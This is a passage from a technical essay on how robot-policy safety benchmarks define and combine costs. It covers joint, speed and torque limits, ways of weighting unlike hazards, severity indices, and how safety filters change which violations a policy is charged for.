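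It is more accurate to allow for this error in the warning band than to move the violation line outwards. The line stays where harm begins, and the band is at least as wide as the error. With an error of 32.5 millimetres, a measured distance of 2 centimetres doesn't establish that the robot touched anything. Rollouts in the band are undecided, and the evaluator can check them on video or with a contact sensor.

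The main objection to wide margins is that they penalise harmless motion. In half of SafeLIBERO's scenarios, the obstacle stands near the object the robot has to pick up. If the gap is 4 centimetres and the required clearance is 5, every successful grasp counts as a violation, and the policy with the lowest cost may be one that never reaches for the object.

*ShieldVLA* gives some evidence on how caution affects task success. Its training procedure switches from pursuing the task to restoring safety when the estimated safety value falls below a cut-off. In the steering task, raising this cut-off from 0 to 0.15 reduced the mean cost from 4.24 to 0.08 and the success rate from 42% to 41%. At 0.20, success fell to 37%. A moderate buffer therefore barely reduced success in this task, but these figures should be treated with caution because the paper's main results give a success rate of 32% for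 the same setting of 0.20. The steering task also has open space for detours, which a crowded kitchen counter may lack.

An evaluator can test whether a required clearance is reasonable before scoring any policy. Cui and colleagues ran a motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene on the hardest version of their hand-avoidance tasks, and it succeeded without a collision in 87% of trials. An evaluator could rerun the planner with a required clearance of 2 centimetres, and then 5. If its success rate falls sharply at 5 centimetres, the tasks leave too little room for that clearance, and a policy's violations there result largely from the rule.

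## When does a joint limit count as a safety violation?

Besides costs for entering hazard zones around external objects, a robot can incur costs for turning its own joints too far, too fast, or with too much torque (turning force). These costs are easy to record because most arms measure their own joints. But "the joint exceeded its limit" can refer to any of four limits, and a robot can cross some of them without damaging anything.

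### Four limits on one joint

A joint's mechanical stop is the angle beyond which it physically can't turn. The rated range is the one the manufacturer specifies for normal use. The software limit is the value beyond which the controller rejects or changes a command. An evaluator can also choose a narrower range and penalize the robot for leaving it. Speed and torque have no mechanical stop, but every motor has a physical maximum for each.

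Franka arms, which have seven joints, are common in robot research. LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 simulate an older model, the Panda, but the current model is the Franka Research 3. The table shows the limits for its second joint from the base. The rated values come from Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026), and the last two rows come from its *Robot and interface specifications*.

| Limit | Angle | Speed | Torque |
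|---|---|---|---|
| Physical maximum | Not in the datasheet | Not in the datasheet | Not in the datasheet |
| Rated range | ±105° | 150°/s | ±87 N·m |
| Software limit | ±105° | 150°/s, less near the ends of the range | ±87 N·m (recommended) |
| Narrower range suggested by the maker | ±88.5° | 57°/s | None |

At 95 degrees, this joint violates only the narrowest range. The manufacturer suggests that range, which the arm doesn't enforce, for motion planners that can't handle a speed limit that varies with the joint's angle. An evaluator who adopted it would penalize motion that the manufacturer permits.

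The software speed limit varies because a joint needs room to brake. For the second joint, with angles in radians, Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives values that work out to

$$\dot q_{\max}(q) = \min\Big(2.62,\ \max\big(0,\ \sqrt{2 \cdot 2.585\,(1.836 - q)} - 0.252\big)\Big)$$

for motion towards the upper end of the range. Ten degrees before the end, the joint may turn at only 40 degrees per second. A cost based on a fixed limit of 150 would miss a joint turning at 100 degrees per second there.

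A joint's rated limit can also differ from its software limit. Franka Emika's *Panda Datasheet* (2019) rates the first four joints at 150 degrees per second, but the control interface allows only about 125 degrees per second. A joint turning at 135 degrees per second therefore exceeds its software limit while staying within its rating.

On a real Franka arm, a command beyond the position or speed limit aborts the motion. A count of violating steps would therefore rarely exceed 1, and an evaluator should log the abort as an event. The torque limit is only a recommended condition. If a command exceeds it, the arm keeps moving but may not follow the requested path exactly.

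An arm can be damaged without crossing a joint limit. Franka Emika's *Panda User Handbook* (2018) counts use outside the specified operating limits as misuse, but it also warns that forcing a locked arm to move makes internal parts slip, which damages the arm and spoils its calibration. This can happen even when every joint is in the middle of its range.

### Ranges chosen by a benchmark

Safety-Gymnasium includes tasks in which one simulated robot hand throws a ball and another catches it. In some of them, Ji and colleagues restrict the forefinger. Safety Joint applies to a single joint, which can move through ±20 degrees but incurs a cost outside ±10:

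$$c_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{ang}_4 \notin [-10^\circ, 10^\circ]\big]$$

Safety Finger adds two joints that can move from 0 to 90 degrees:

$$c_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{ang}_2 \notin [22.5^\circ, 67.5^\circ]\ \text{or}\ \text{ang}_3 \notin [22.5^\circ, 67.5^\circ]\ \text{or}\ \text{ang}_4 \notin [-10^\circ, 10^\circ]\big]$$

Each joint's permitted range is half of its full range of motion. As with Safety Gym's indicator, the cost is 1 per step whether one joint is outside its permitted range or all three are. Even a motionless finger incurs a cost of 1 at every step if the second joint rests at 0 degrees.

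The joint can move to 20 degrees, and nothing physical happens at 10. The 10-degree limit tests whether a learning algorithm can find a way to throw and catch using only half of the finger's range, which is reasonable if the algorithm receives the cost during training. A finished VLA policy that never received this cost has no information about the limit, so a high cost shows only that its usual motion goes past 10 degrees. The cost would be a better measure of safety if the limit had a physical reason, such as a cable that rubs when the finger bends too far.

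### Speed limits for the whole body

In Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, simulated robots earn more reward by moving faster but must stay within a speed limit. For a robot that moves in a plane, Ji and colleagues base the cost on its overall speed, $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$. In CRAX, whose velocity tasks are based on these, Tomilin and colleagues assign the same cost for any speed over the limit.

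Without any incentive to slow down, robots break the limit most of the time. When Ji and colleagues trained a four-legged "ant" with PPO, which ignores costs, its cost per episode was roughly 960, about 38 times the budget of 25. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost, the ant broke the limit on nearly every step of a 1,000-step episode. Across the velocity tasks, adding an adjustable penalty reduced the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. Some of the lost reward was unavoidable because the reward is largely for speed.

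These tasks limit the speed of the body, not the joints. A robot that falls over and thrashes its legs has fast joints but a slow body, so it might incur no cost. For an arm fixed to a table, the nearest equivalent is a limit on the speed of the hand.

### Commanded and measured values

A commanded value is the target that the policy or controller sets for a joint, and a measured value is what a sensor records. If a policy commands a hand resting on a table to move 5 centimetres down, the commanded joint angles change, but the measured angles barely do, and the torque rises as the motors push the hand against the table.

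Software can also alter a command before the robot executes it. For example, Franka Robotics supplies optional signal processing that changes a user's commands to fit the limits of its interface. If a policy asks for 170 degrees from a joint with a limit of 166, a cost based on the original command records a violation, while a cost based on the measured angle probably doesn't. The evaluator has to log both the original command and the measured angle to decide whether to penalize the policy in such cases.

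A person or a falling object can also push a joint past a limit that the policy never commanded it to cross. Measured values are better evidence of strain on the robot than commanded values, which better reflect the policy's behavior.

### Policies that choose only the hand's pose

Many VLA policies output a pose for the hand (its position and orientation), or a change in that pose, rather than joint angles. An inverse-kinematics solver, or a controller that does a similar job, then computes how the joints should move. robosuite, the simulation framework on which LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 are built, has some controllers that take joint positions, velocities or torques and others that take hand poses.

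Six numbers describe a hand's pose, but a Franka has seven joints, so the arm can hold its hand still while swinging its elbow from side to side. The solver determines where the elbow goes. For the same policy output, a joint may stay in mid-range with one solver and reach its limit with another.

Speed depends on the arm's posture as well. Take a simplified arm with two 40-centimetre segments and an elbow. If the hand moves straight outwards at speed $v$, the elbow has to turn at

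$$\frac{v}{0.4\,\sin(\beta/2)} \text{ radians per second},$$

where $\beta$ is the angle by which the elbow is bent. At a hand speed of 10 centimetres per second, that is 20 degrees per second with the elbow bent by 90 degrees, and 164 with it bent by only 10. The policy has asked for the same hand speed, yet the elbow in the second case exceeds a 150-degree limit.

When a user commands hand poses on a real Franka, the interface derives the joint angles and speeds and checks those too. A pose command can therefore look harmless and still break a joint limit, for example by stretching the arm almost straight. The resulting cost reflects both the policy, which commanded the pose, and the solver, which computed the joint angles. An evaluator who compares joint costs should use the same solver for every policy and name it in the report.

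### Why did no policy exceed the torque cap?

In SafeVLA-Bench, Fan and colleagues found that no policy violated the 87-newton-metre torque limit in either the tabletop or the kitchen tasks. Gentle movement probably doesn't explain this, because the force between arm and furniture exceeded 200 newtons in 36% of the kitchen rollouts where the rule on such contact applied. A steady 200-newton push, applied at right angles half a metre from a joint's axis, puts 100 newton-metres of torque on that joint.

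Most of those contacts were brief, however, which may explain how both results can be true. In a brief collision, the arm's momentum, rather than the motors, supplies much of the force. Fan and colleagues record the torque that the simulated motors apply, so a hard collision can leave their figure almost unchanged.

Results for the rejected ninth rule, on the twisting load from outside contacts, support this. Its limit was also 87 newton-metres, and three policies exceeded it in 4.0 to 6.5% of rollouts on one set of tabletop tasks, with a peak load of about 240 newton-metres. The arms therefore sometimes experienced large twisting loads that didn't show up in the motor torque.

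Another possible explanation is saturation, in which a motor reaches its maximum torque and can't apply any more. robosuite's controllers take an actuator range as a setting. If the simulated motors can't exceed 87 newton-metres, no policy can violate the rule. A motor at exactly 87 would also pass, because Fan and colleagues count a margin of zero as safe.

They rescored the rollouts with a looser cap of 176 newton-metres, and nothing changed. But raising a limit that no rollout had exceeded could not have produced a violation, so this doesn't help choose between the explanations. They also say that torque never comes near the cap. If so, the motors weren't stuck at 87 newton-metres, although they could still have a lower maximum. A plot of the peak torque at each joint would help settle this, because readings from saturated motors would cluster at a single value.

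The cap is also too loose for part of the arm. The rule takes the highest torque among all the joints and compares it with 87:

$$\max_j |\tau_j| < 87$$

That is the rated limit for joints 1 to 4. The three joints nearest the hand have a limit of 12, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their cap is lenient for these. Suppose the shoulder applies 40 newton-metres and a wrist joint applies 30. The highest value is 40, so the rollout passes, even though the wrist is at 2.5 times its rated torque. A better rule would divide each torque by that joint's own limit:

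$$\max_j \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_j^{\max}} \le 1$$

This would be quick to test. The record format that Fan and colleagues specify for new benchmarks includes the torque at every joint, and rescoring 600 stored rollouts with an extra rule took them 1.3 seconds. But if the simulator also limits the wrist motors to 12 newton-metres, the new rule wouldn't flag any violations either. The evaluator would then have to count the steps each motor spends at its maximum torque.

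The cap is certainly loose, but we do not know whether any wrist joint exceeded 12 newton-metres or what role saturation played. The lack of recorded violations is therefore very weak evidence that a policy is gentle with the robot. Because every policy passes this rule, the overall safety score is also less demanding than the number of active rules suggests.

### Does excessive speed predict failure?

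Evaluators and engineers often monitor speed, hoping to detect trouble. Gupta used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to test whether the number of speed violations in an episode predicts that the robot will fail its task. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has more violations than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half.

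For example, suppose two failed episodes have 5 and 1 violations, and two successful ones have 3 and 0. The failed episode has more violations in three of the four failed-successful pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score below 0.5 means successful episodes tend to have more violations.

| Policy | Task | Episodes | AUROC for speed violations | AUROC for reversals |
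|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT | Pushing a block in a plane | 100 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| ACT | Passing a cube between two arms | 50 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Diffusion Policy | Pushing a block in a plane | 100 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

The last column is for a different monitor, which measures how often the commanded action changes sign. This monitor predicted failure much better, probably because a robot that keeps reversing is making little progress.

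Gupta concludes that speed violations don't predict failure for any of the policies. That is fair for ACT and Diffusion Policy, but they may weakly predict failure for VQ-BeT, where the score is 0.69. The score of 0.41 isn't clearly worse than guessing, because another monitor with the same score on the same number of episodes had an uncertainty interval of 0.30 to 0.54.

The study was in simulation and provides little evidence about the physical limits of joints. The block-pushing task has no joints, and "velocity" in both tasks means the change from one commanded action to the next. For the two-armed robot, Gupta set each joint's limit at the 99th percentile of the changes in the demonstrations. A violation therefore means the policy commanded an unusually large change, which the motors might have handled easily.

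Task failure and harm are different things. Gupta suggests that Diffusion Policy's successful episodes had slightly more violations because they involved larger, more confident movements. Such a movement can complete the task and still be dangerous, since doubling an arm's speed quadruples its kinetic energy. A robot that slowly puts the cube in the wrong place has failed without hurting anything. Speed predicts task failure poorly, which is a good reason not to use it as a failure alarm but no reason to remove a speed limit meant to protect people.

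An evaluator would have to compare a joint cost with harmful outcomes, such as hard impacts or worn gears, to find out whether it tracks harm. Harm also depends on context, since the same speed could be harmless in an empty room but dangerous beside a child. Fan and colleagues report when the hand exceeds 1 metre per second but leave this out of their safety score, partly because their recordings don't include the distance to a person or the arm's stopping distance.

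### Scaling the cost by the width of the range

To make a joint cost reflect how far the joint is past its limit, an evaluator can divide the excess by the width of the permitted range:

$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ x_j - u_j,\ l_j - x_j)}{u_j - l_j}$$

$x_j$ is the measured value for joint $j$, and $l_j$ and $u_j$ are its lower and upper limits. The table shows the formula applied to the Safety Finger ranges and the Franka's rated torques.

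| Measured value | Permitted range | Excess | Width | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger joint 4 at 12° | −10° to 10° | 2° | 20° | 0.10 |
| Finger joint 2 at 72° | 22.5° to 67.5° | 4.5° | 45° | 0.10 |
| Wrist torque of 15 N·m | −12 to 12 N·m | 3 N·m | 24 N·m | 0.125 |
| Shoulder torque of 90 N·m | −87 to 87 N·m | 3 N·m | 174 N·m | 0.017 |

An excess of 3 newton-metres adds about seven times as much cost at the wrist as at the shoulder, which makes sense because the wrist is much weaker. If the first finger joint stays at 12 degrees for 20 steps, its total cost is 2, compared with 20 under the original rule. Dividing by the range also removes the units, but an excess of a tenth of the torque range isn't necessarily as harmful as an excess of a tenth of the angular range.

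The formula has a weakness when the evaluator chooses the range, because narrowing the range raises the cost both by increasing the excess and by shrinking the width. With a limit of ±5 degrees instead of ±10, the finger joint at 12 degrees would have a cost of 7/10, or 0.7, seven times as high for the same position.

For angles, a better divisor is the distance between the chosen limit and the end of the joint's travel. The finger joint can reach 20 degrees. At 12 degrees, its cost would be 2/10, or 0.2, with a limit of 10 degrees, and 7/15, or 0.47, with a limit of 5 degrees. The evaluator's choice of limit still affects the score, but a cost of 1 always means that the joint can turn no further.

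## Can unlike hazards be added into one cost?

An evaluator can add unitless costs across hazards, but the sum is meaningful only if equal costs represent equal harm. If one robot strikes a person and another brushes a vase, someone must decide how many brushed vases are as bad as one struck person before the robots can be compared by a single cost.

The Safety Gym indicator that Ray and colleagues used requires no decision about how to weight different hazards, because the cost is 1 whatever the robot hits. Safety Gym has no people, but under the same rule a step spent striking a person would have the same cost as a step spent brushing a vase. A second violation at the same step adds nothing to the cost, so an agent trained on it has no reason to avoid the vases within reach while it is inside a hazard circle.

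Collision rates have a similar flaw. Li and colleagues point out in their survey of VLA safety that a collision rate counts all collisions equally, however severe.

### Four ways to combine two hazards

Suppose that over the same set of rollouts, policy A touches a person twice and knocks no objects, while policy B touches nobody and knocks 15 objects. Let $C_1$ be the number of touches and $C_2$ the number of knocked objects. An evaluator could compare the policies using:

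- a weighted sum, $C = w_1 C_1 + w_2 C_2$;
- separate budgets, with a policy passing only if $C_1 \le d_1$ and $C_2 \le d_2$;
- a strict priority order, in which the policy with the higher $C_1$ is worse, and $C_2$ matters only if the two are tied on $C_1$;
- the worst normalised depth, $\max_k \min(1, e_k/\Delta_k)$, where $e_k$ is the largest excess over the violation threshold for hazard $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is the excess that counts as severe.

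The last rule depends on how bad each contact was. For the table, we assume that A's harder touch went 10% of the way from the threshold to the severe level, and B's worst knock went 60% of the way.

| Rule | A | B | Worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with no weights | 2 | 15 | B |
| Sum with a weight of 5 on people | 10 | 15 | B |
| Sum with a weight of 10 on people | 20 | 15 | A |
| Budgets of 0 touches and 20 knocks | Fails | Passes | A |
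| Budgets of 0 touches and 10 knocks | Fails | Fails | Undecided |
| People first, then objects | 2 touches | 0 touches | A |
| Worst normalised depth | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |

### Weights as exchange rates

If touching a person has weight $w$ and knocking an object has weight 1, policy A's two touches cost $2w$ and policy B's fifteen knocked objects cost 15. A has the lower cost only if $w$ is below 7.5. An evaluator who sets $w$ to 10 is asserting that touching a person is as bad as knocking ten objects. The robot's sensor data can't confirm or refute that, so someone has to defend the choice of weight.

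A plain sum has the same problem, because it gives every kind of violation a weight of 1. Safety-CHORES adds its five kinds of violation this way, so disturbing a heap of cushions can add as much to the cost as disturbing a gas canister.

Lyu and colleagues use a weighted sum as their main figure for ranking policies, but they don't give the weights. *ShieldVLA* does give some, in a prompt that asks a vision-language model to estimate a small robot's safety cost from its camera image. The model gives each of several rubrics a score $s_i$ from 0 to 1, and the software computes

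$$\text{cost} = \frac{25}{19}\sum_i w_i s_i.$$

With a weight of 5 on the contact rubric, a robot that scores 1 for contact and 0 on everything else has a cost of 6.6, while one that scores 0.3 on every rubric has a cost of 7.5. A contact score of 0.3 means the robot is within about one robot's width of an obstacle. A robot touching an obstacle would probably score on other rubrics too, but these weights allow several mild concerns to add up to a higher cost than a collision.

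One way to weight hazards is by their monetary cost. Li and colleagues describe CostNav, a navigation benchmark that subtracts the weighted costs of collision damage, spilled cargo and delay from the revenue for completing a task. A repair bill is a good basis for weighting broken cargo, but there is no comparable bill for frightening or bruising someone. CostNav's formula also lets revenue offset harm, as fares did in OpenAI's self-driving car example.

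### Separate budgets

A CMDP can set a separate budget for each cost. Ray and colleagues used a single budget of 25 for all hazards, so an agent could use all of it pressing wrong buttons or all of it colliding with moving objects. With separate budgets, an agent can't make up for hitting one kind of object by being careful around another.

Each budget can also be justified separately, without comparing a person with an object. The limit of zero touches might come from a rule about working near people, and the limit of 20 knocks from what the objects' owner will tolerate.

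The drawback is that budgets don't rank the policies that pass or the policies that fail. For example, A and B both fail when the limit on knocked objects is 10. A policy that knocks 19 objects and one that knocks none both pass when the limit is 20.

Separate budgets work in training too. The Lagrangian method from Safety Gym extends to several costs by giving each its own multiplier:

$$f(\theta) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(J_{c_i}(\theta) - d_i\big)$$

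The multipliers act as weights, but the algorithm adjusts them until the policy meets the budgets, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. A tolerable number of knocked objects is also easier to discuss than a weight of 7.5.

### Strict priority

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraints below every agent that satisfies them. An evaluator could apply the same strict priority to hazards, ranking hazards to people above hazards to objects.

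This matches a common intuition, but it has awkward consequences. A policy that touches a person once in 10,000 rollouts would rank below one that never touches a person but smashes a vase in every rollout. Two policies that both touch people will also rarely have exactly the same average number of touches, so the count of objects would almost never affect their order.

Treating small differences as ties seems like an obvious repair, but it can produce a circle. Suppose three policies have these counts, and a difference of one touch counts as a tie:

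| Policy | Touches | Knocked objects |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 1 | 5 |
| R | 2 | 0 |

Q beats P because they tie on touches and Q knocks fewer objects. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R because they differ by two touches, which is too many for a tie, so no policy is best. Grouping touch counts into fixed bands, such as "none", "one to five" and "more than five", prevents this cycle, though two policies in different bands may differ by only one touch.

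### Worst normalised depth

Fan and colleagues score depth in SafeVLA-Bench with what they call the Violation Severity Index (VSI). Each rule has a violation threshold $\tau$ and a severe anchor $s$, a value at which the violation counts as fully severe. If $x$ is the highest value that the rule's measurement reaches in a rollout, the depth is

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ x-\tau)}{s-\tau}\right).$$

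The score is 0 if the robot keeps the rule, rises linearly above the threshold, and is capped at 1. A rollout's score is the depth of its worst violation, and the VSI is the average score over all rollouts, with safe ones counted as 0.

| Rule | Threshold | Severe anchor | Reason for the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force | 200 N | 400 N | A factor of two borrowed from a standard on contact between robots and people |
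| Displacement of a bystander object | 5 mm | 10 mm | The difference between touching and pushing |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | 30° | A cup of water spills |
| Slip in the gripper | 2 cm | 5 cm | The object has clearly fallen |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | 174 N·m | Twice the limit |

The 450-newton impact from the earlier pair of rollouts is 250 newtons over its threshold. Dividing by the threshold of 200 gives 1.25, which is capped at 1. The cup tilted to 16 degrees is one degree over its threshold, and dividing by 15 gives about 0.07. The summed cost ranked the tilt as worse, at 60 compared with 1 for the impact, because the tilt lasted longer. A weighted sum would have to weight force more than 60 times as heavily as tilt to rank the impact as worse, as the VSI does.

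The VSI's anchors act as implicit weights. A depth of 0.2 corresponds to 40 newtons of excess force, 3 degrees of excess tilt or 1 millimetre of excess displacement. Pushing a salt shaker 10 millimetres therefore scores 1, the same as a 400-newton blow and more than a 350-newton blow, which scores 0.75. If the displacement anchor were 50 millimetres, the push would score 0.11.

Fan and colleagues write that an anchor marks where a violation clearly exceeds what its rule is meant to capture, and they acknowledge that equal scores don't mean equal harm. The force anchor's factor of two, for example, comes from the standard's separate limits for brief and sustained contact with a human body, and they describe its use here as a heuristic.

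The cap and the maximum also discard information. A blow of 4,000 newtons scores the same as one of 400, and a rollout with five severe violations scores the same as a rollout with one. Even the lightest contact between parts of the robot's own arm scores 1, because the software records only whether contact happened. The index therefore doesn't measure the total harm a rollout caused, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge.

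Even so, measuring the depth of violations can rank policies differently from counting unsafe successes. Of the nine policies tested on the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3% of rollouts, but the deepest violations, with a VSI of 0.318. A later model, π0.5, had more unsafe successes, at 19.8%, but the lowest VSI, at 0.195.

The figures disagree partly because they cover different rollouts. The VSI includes failed rollouts, while the other figure counts only unsafe successes. π0 had few successes that could be unsafe because it completed only 32% of its tasks, the lowest rate of the nine policies. But its violations were also deeper when they occurred. Dividing each policy's VSI by its share of unsafe rollouts gives an average depth of 0.57 for π0 and 0.40 for π0.5.

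### Severity classes in system safety

Engineers in other fields have faced the same problem for decades, and many of them sort harms into classes. MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition of the US military's system-safety standard, has four: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. A death is catastrophic, and an injury that makes someone miss a day of work is marginal. The same scale covers financial loss, and a loss of $10 million or more is also catastrophic, so the standard implies a rough exchange rate between injury and money.

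Numbering such classes and adding the numbers doesn't work. Krisper (2021) explains why in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's distinction between types of scale. On a ratio scale, such as weight, differences and ratios have a meaning, so 4 kilograms is twice 2 kilograms. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the places in a race. If marginal injuries are numbered 2 and critical injuries 3, it doesn't follow that two marginal injuries are at least as bad as a critical one.

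The sum depends on the numbers assigned to the classes. Krisper lists several common schemes for five levels, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Suppose robot A causes one "very high" harm and robot B causes three "medium" ones. Under the first scheme, A scores 5 and B scores 9, so B is worse. Under the second, A scores 16 and B scores 12, so A is worse. Both schemes preserve the order of the classes, and the classes provide no basis for choosing between them.

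Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that numerical scores can misrepresent preferences. When an analyst numbers four classes from 1 to 4, a catastrophic outcome counts for only a third more than a serious one. The person responsible for the decision may consider it five times as important, but the analyst hasn't asked them. The scores in *ShieldVLA*'s prompt have the same problem. A robot whose camera view is more than half filled by an obstacle scores 0.6 for contact, twice the score for being one robot's width away, although the descriptions only support ranking one above the other.

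Classes can also hide amounts that an evaluator could add without making a value judgement, such as pounds of spilled fuel. Krisper repeats an example based on an older edition of the military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both are arguably frequent enough for the top frequency class, so the 10-pound spill ranks higher. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the other.

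Krisper concludes that engineers should abandon such classes and estimate actual quantities, with their uncertainty. This is good advice for hazards that end in the same kind of damage. The damage simulator OopsieVerse follows it to some extent by converting force, heat and liquid into a loss of "health" for each object, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a hot pan and a hard knock can both count against the same laptop. But 10 points of damage to a laptop and 10 to a wooden spoon are still different losses, and neither is comparable to a burned hand. Better measurement doesn't determine how much weight each loss should get in a single cost.

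Severity classes are useful even if nobody adds their numbers. An evaluator can count the events in each class and set a separate limit for each, such as at most one marginal event per hundred rollouts and no critical events.

### One number or several?

A single number is useful in practice because comparing policies hazard by hazard rarely shows which is safer. Without weights, one policy is clearly safer than another only if it is at least as good on every hazard and better on at least one. Ray and colleagues use this test, called dominance, to compare agents that satisfy the constraints on reward and cost rate.

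Fan and colleagues publish each policy's violation rate for each kitchen rule. By these rates, one policy dominates the other in only two of the 36 possible pairings of the nine policies. GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 would also dominate WorldDreamer if not for the rule on force between a held object and furniture, which it violates in 0.3% of rollouts, compared with 0.2% for WorldDreamer. With 900 rollouts per policy, that is a difference of about one rollout.

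A single verdict is also convenient for training. The preference training described earlier needed only one label per successful rollout, safe or unsafe, covering all the rules together. It reduced the average VSI from 0.107 to 0.060. Separate budgets can guide training too, but they require an algorithm that handles several constraints.

Anyone who has to choose between A and B trades people against objects, whether or not they state a weight. Choosing B on the basis of these costs implies that a touch is at least 7.5 times as bad as a knocked object. The trade-off remains even if people refuse to put a number on injury, as some do because they find it offensive, and an unstated weight is harder to criticise.

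That argument is good for someone choosing for themselves, but weaker for a benchmark designer, who chooses for strangers. A home with a toddler needs different weights from a warehouse with no people in it. Once the designer has added the costs, neither user can recover the separate counts from the total.

A single total can hide how the two kitchen policies differ. π0.5 exceeded the limit on contact force less often than π0 (33.7% of rollouts versus 51.7%), but it exceeded the limit on tilting carried objects more often (19.4% versus 8.0%). If only these two rules count, π0 is the worse policy unless a tilt violation weighs more than about 1.6 times as much as a force violation. Someone who wants a robot to carry soup might well give tilt that much weight, but someone who wants it to put away tins probably wouldn't.

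A benchmark can serve both kinds of user by publishing the separate costs, any weights it uses to combine them, and the weight at which each close ranking reverses. A reader who thinks a tilt is twice as bad as a hard contact can then see that π0.5 is the worse choice. If a ranking reverses only at an absurd weight, such as one that equates a thousand broken vases with one bruise, the exact choice of weight hardly matters.

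## Who is charged when a controller or safety filter changes the action?

Each cost is based on what the robot did, which may differ from what the policy commanded. Suppose an arm is carrying a cup across a table and the policy commands a movement straight into a vase. A safety filter changes the command before the robot executes it, and the arm goes around the vase. The executed motion has a cost of 0, although the policy would have hit the vase without the filter.

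### From the policy's output to the motors

In the simulated tests of Hu and colleagues, the policy outputs seven numbers per action: three for the hand's velocity, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Software scales these into physical units, so a velocity command of 1 moves the hand at 0.2 metres per second. Many systems also clip commands, replacing any number outside a permitted range with the nearest limit. Hu and colleagues' safety filter, AEGIS, then adjusts the command, and a controller converts the result into motor torques. Some robots use an inverse-kinematics step before this conversion.

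| Stage | It can remove a violation by | It can hide a violation if | It can create a violation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling and clipping | slowing a command that was too fast | the log keeps only the clipped command | changing the direction of the motion |
| Safety filter | steering the hand around a vase | the log keeps only the corrected command | steering the hand into something else |
| Inverse kinematics and controller | stopping short of a forbidden position | the evaluator scores the commanded path and the arm takes another | swinging the elbow into an object |

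Clipping can change the direction of a movement because it usually limits each number in the command separately. If the policy commands 2 units forward and 0.5 to the left, the hand should move 14 degrees left of straight ahead. Clipping each number to a maximum of 1 leaves 1 forward and 0.5 left, so the hand moves 27 degrees left instead and may hit a vase that the original path would have missed. Shrinking all the numbers by the same factor preserves the direction.

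A filter can also act later in the control chain, correcting joint torques instead of the commanded motion of the hand. Agarwal compared the two, and the robot collided more often with the torque filter in all six test conditions, by 8 to 37 percentage points. But the two filters guarded different parts of the arm, so the result doesn't show which level protects better.

Filtering can also make the collision record less reliable. *VLPSA* (2026), which tests a whole-arm filter, reports that 89% of the simulator's recorded collisions involved real penetration when the policy ran alone, but only 41% did with the filter. If the simulator had recorded 100 collisions without the filter and 40 with it, 89 and about 16 would have been real, so the raw record would understate the filter's benefit.

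### Three records

To separate the policy from the system around it, an evaluator can keep three records. The executed cost is the ordinary one, based on what the robot did. The proposed cost covers the violations that the policy's own actions would have caused. The third record is the number and size of the interventions:

$$N = \sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[a_t^{\text{exec}} \ne a_t^{\text{prop}}\big], \qquad D = \sum_t \big\lVert a_t^{\text{exec}} - a_t^{\text{prop}} \big\rVert$$

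Here $a_t^{\text{prop}}$ is the action the policy proposed at step $t$ and $a_t^{\text{exec}}$ is the one the robot executed.

The proposed cost is counterfactual because the robot never executed the proposed action. To measure it in a simulator, the evaluator saves the state, executes the proposed action, records any violation, restores the saved state and then executes the corrected action. The saved state has to include velocities, contacts and random seeds as well as positions. Even then, the restored state may not match the original exactly. For one experiment, *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* had to modify its simulator's rendering and contact processing to make branching from a saved state reproducible. Its replay checks still couldn't certify that the simulator restored every hidden variable.

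The evaluator also has to decide how long to follow the proposed path. A single step is often too short. If the hand is 1.5 centimetres from the vase and moves 1 centimetre per step, the proposed action doesn't touch the vase, though the next one probably would. But if the policy continues on its own for many steps, the comparison is no longer about one action.

Runs with and without correction diverge at the first changed action. From then on, the robot is in a different place, its cameras record different images and the policy responds to them. In one navigation task from *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, a robot looking for an apple executed the same first 68 actions with and without the correction method. The uncorrected robot then kept retrying blocked moves and failed with a cost of 23, while the corrected one reached the apple with a cost of 11.

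Adding up proposed violations along a filtered run doesn't give the cost the policy would have incurred without the filter. Suppose a filter holds the robot's hand just short of a vase while the policy pushes towards it for 40 steps. That counts as up to 40 proposed violations, but without the filter the hand might have knocked the vase over on the first push and moved on.

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem when a human operator takes over. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo simulates what its software would have done if the operator hadn't intervened, but only for a few seconds afterwards. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) tests whether a different planner would have avoided a crash. It restarts the simulation only one reaction time before the crash, because an earlier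 restart could change the whole trajectory.

### One hundred paired rollouts

For a score covering whole rollouts, it is simpler to run each one twice from the same starting state, once with the filter and once without. Suppose an evaluator does this for 100 starting states:

| | Violation with the filter | No violation with the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation without the filter | 2 | 28 | 30 |
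| No violation without the filter | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The policy's violation rate is 30%, and the whole system's is 4%. The filter prevented violations in 28 rollouts and introduced them in 2. Those 2 new cases come from the combination of policy and filter, because in those rollouts the policy was safe alone and the filter acted only on what the policy proposed.

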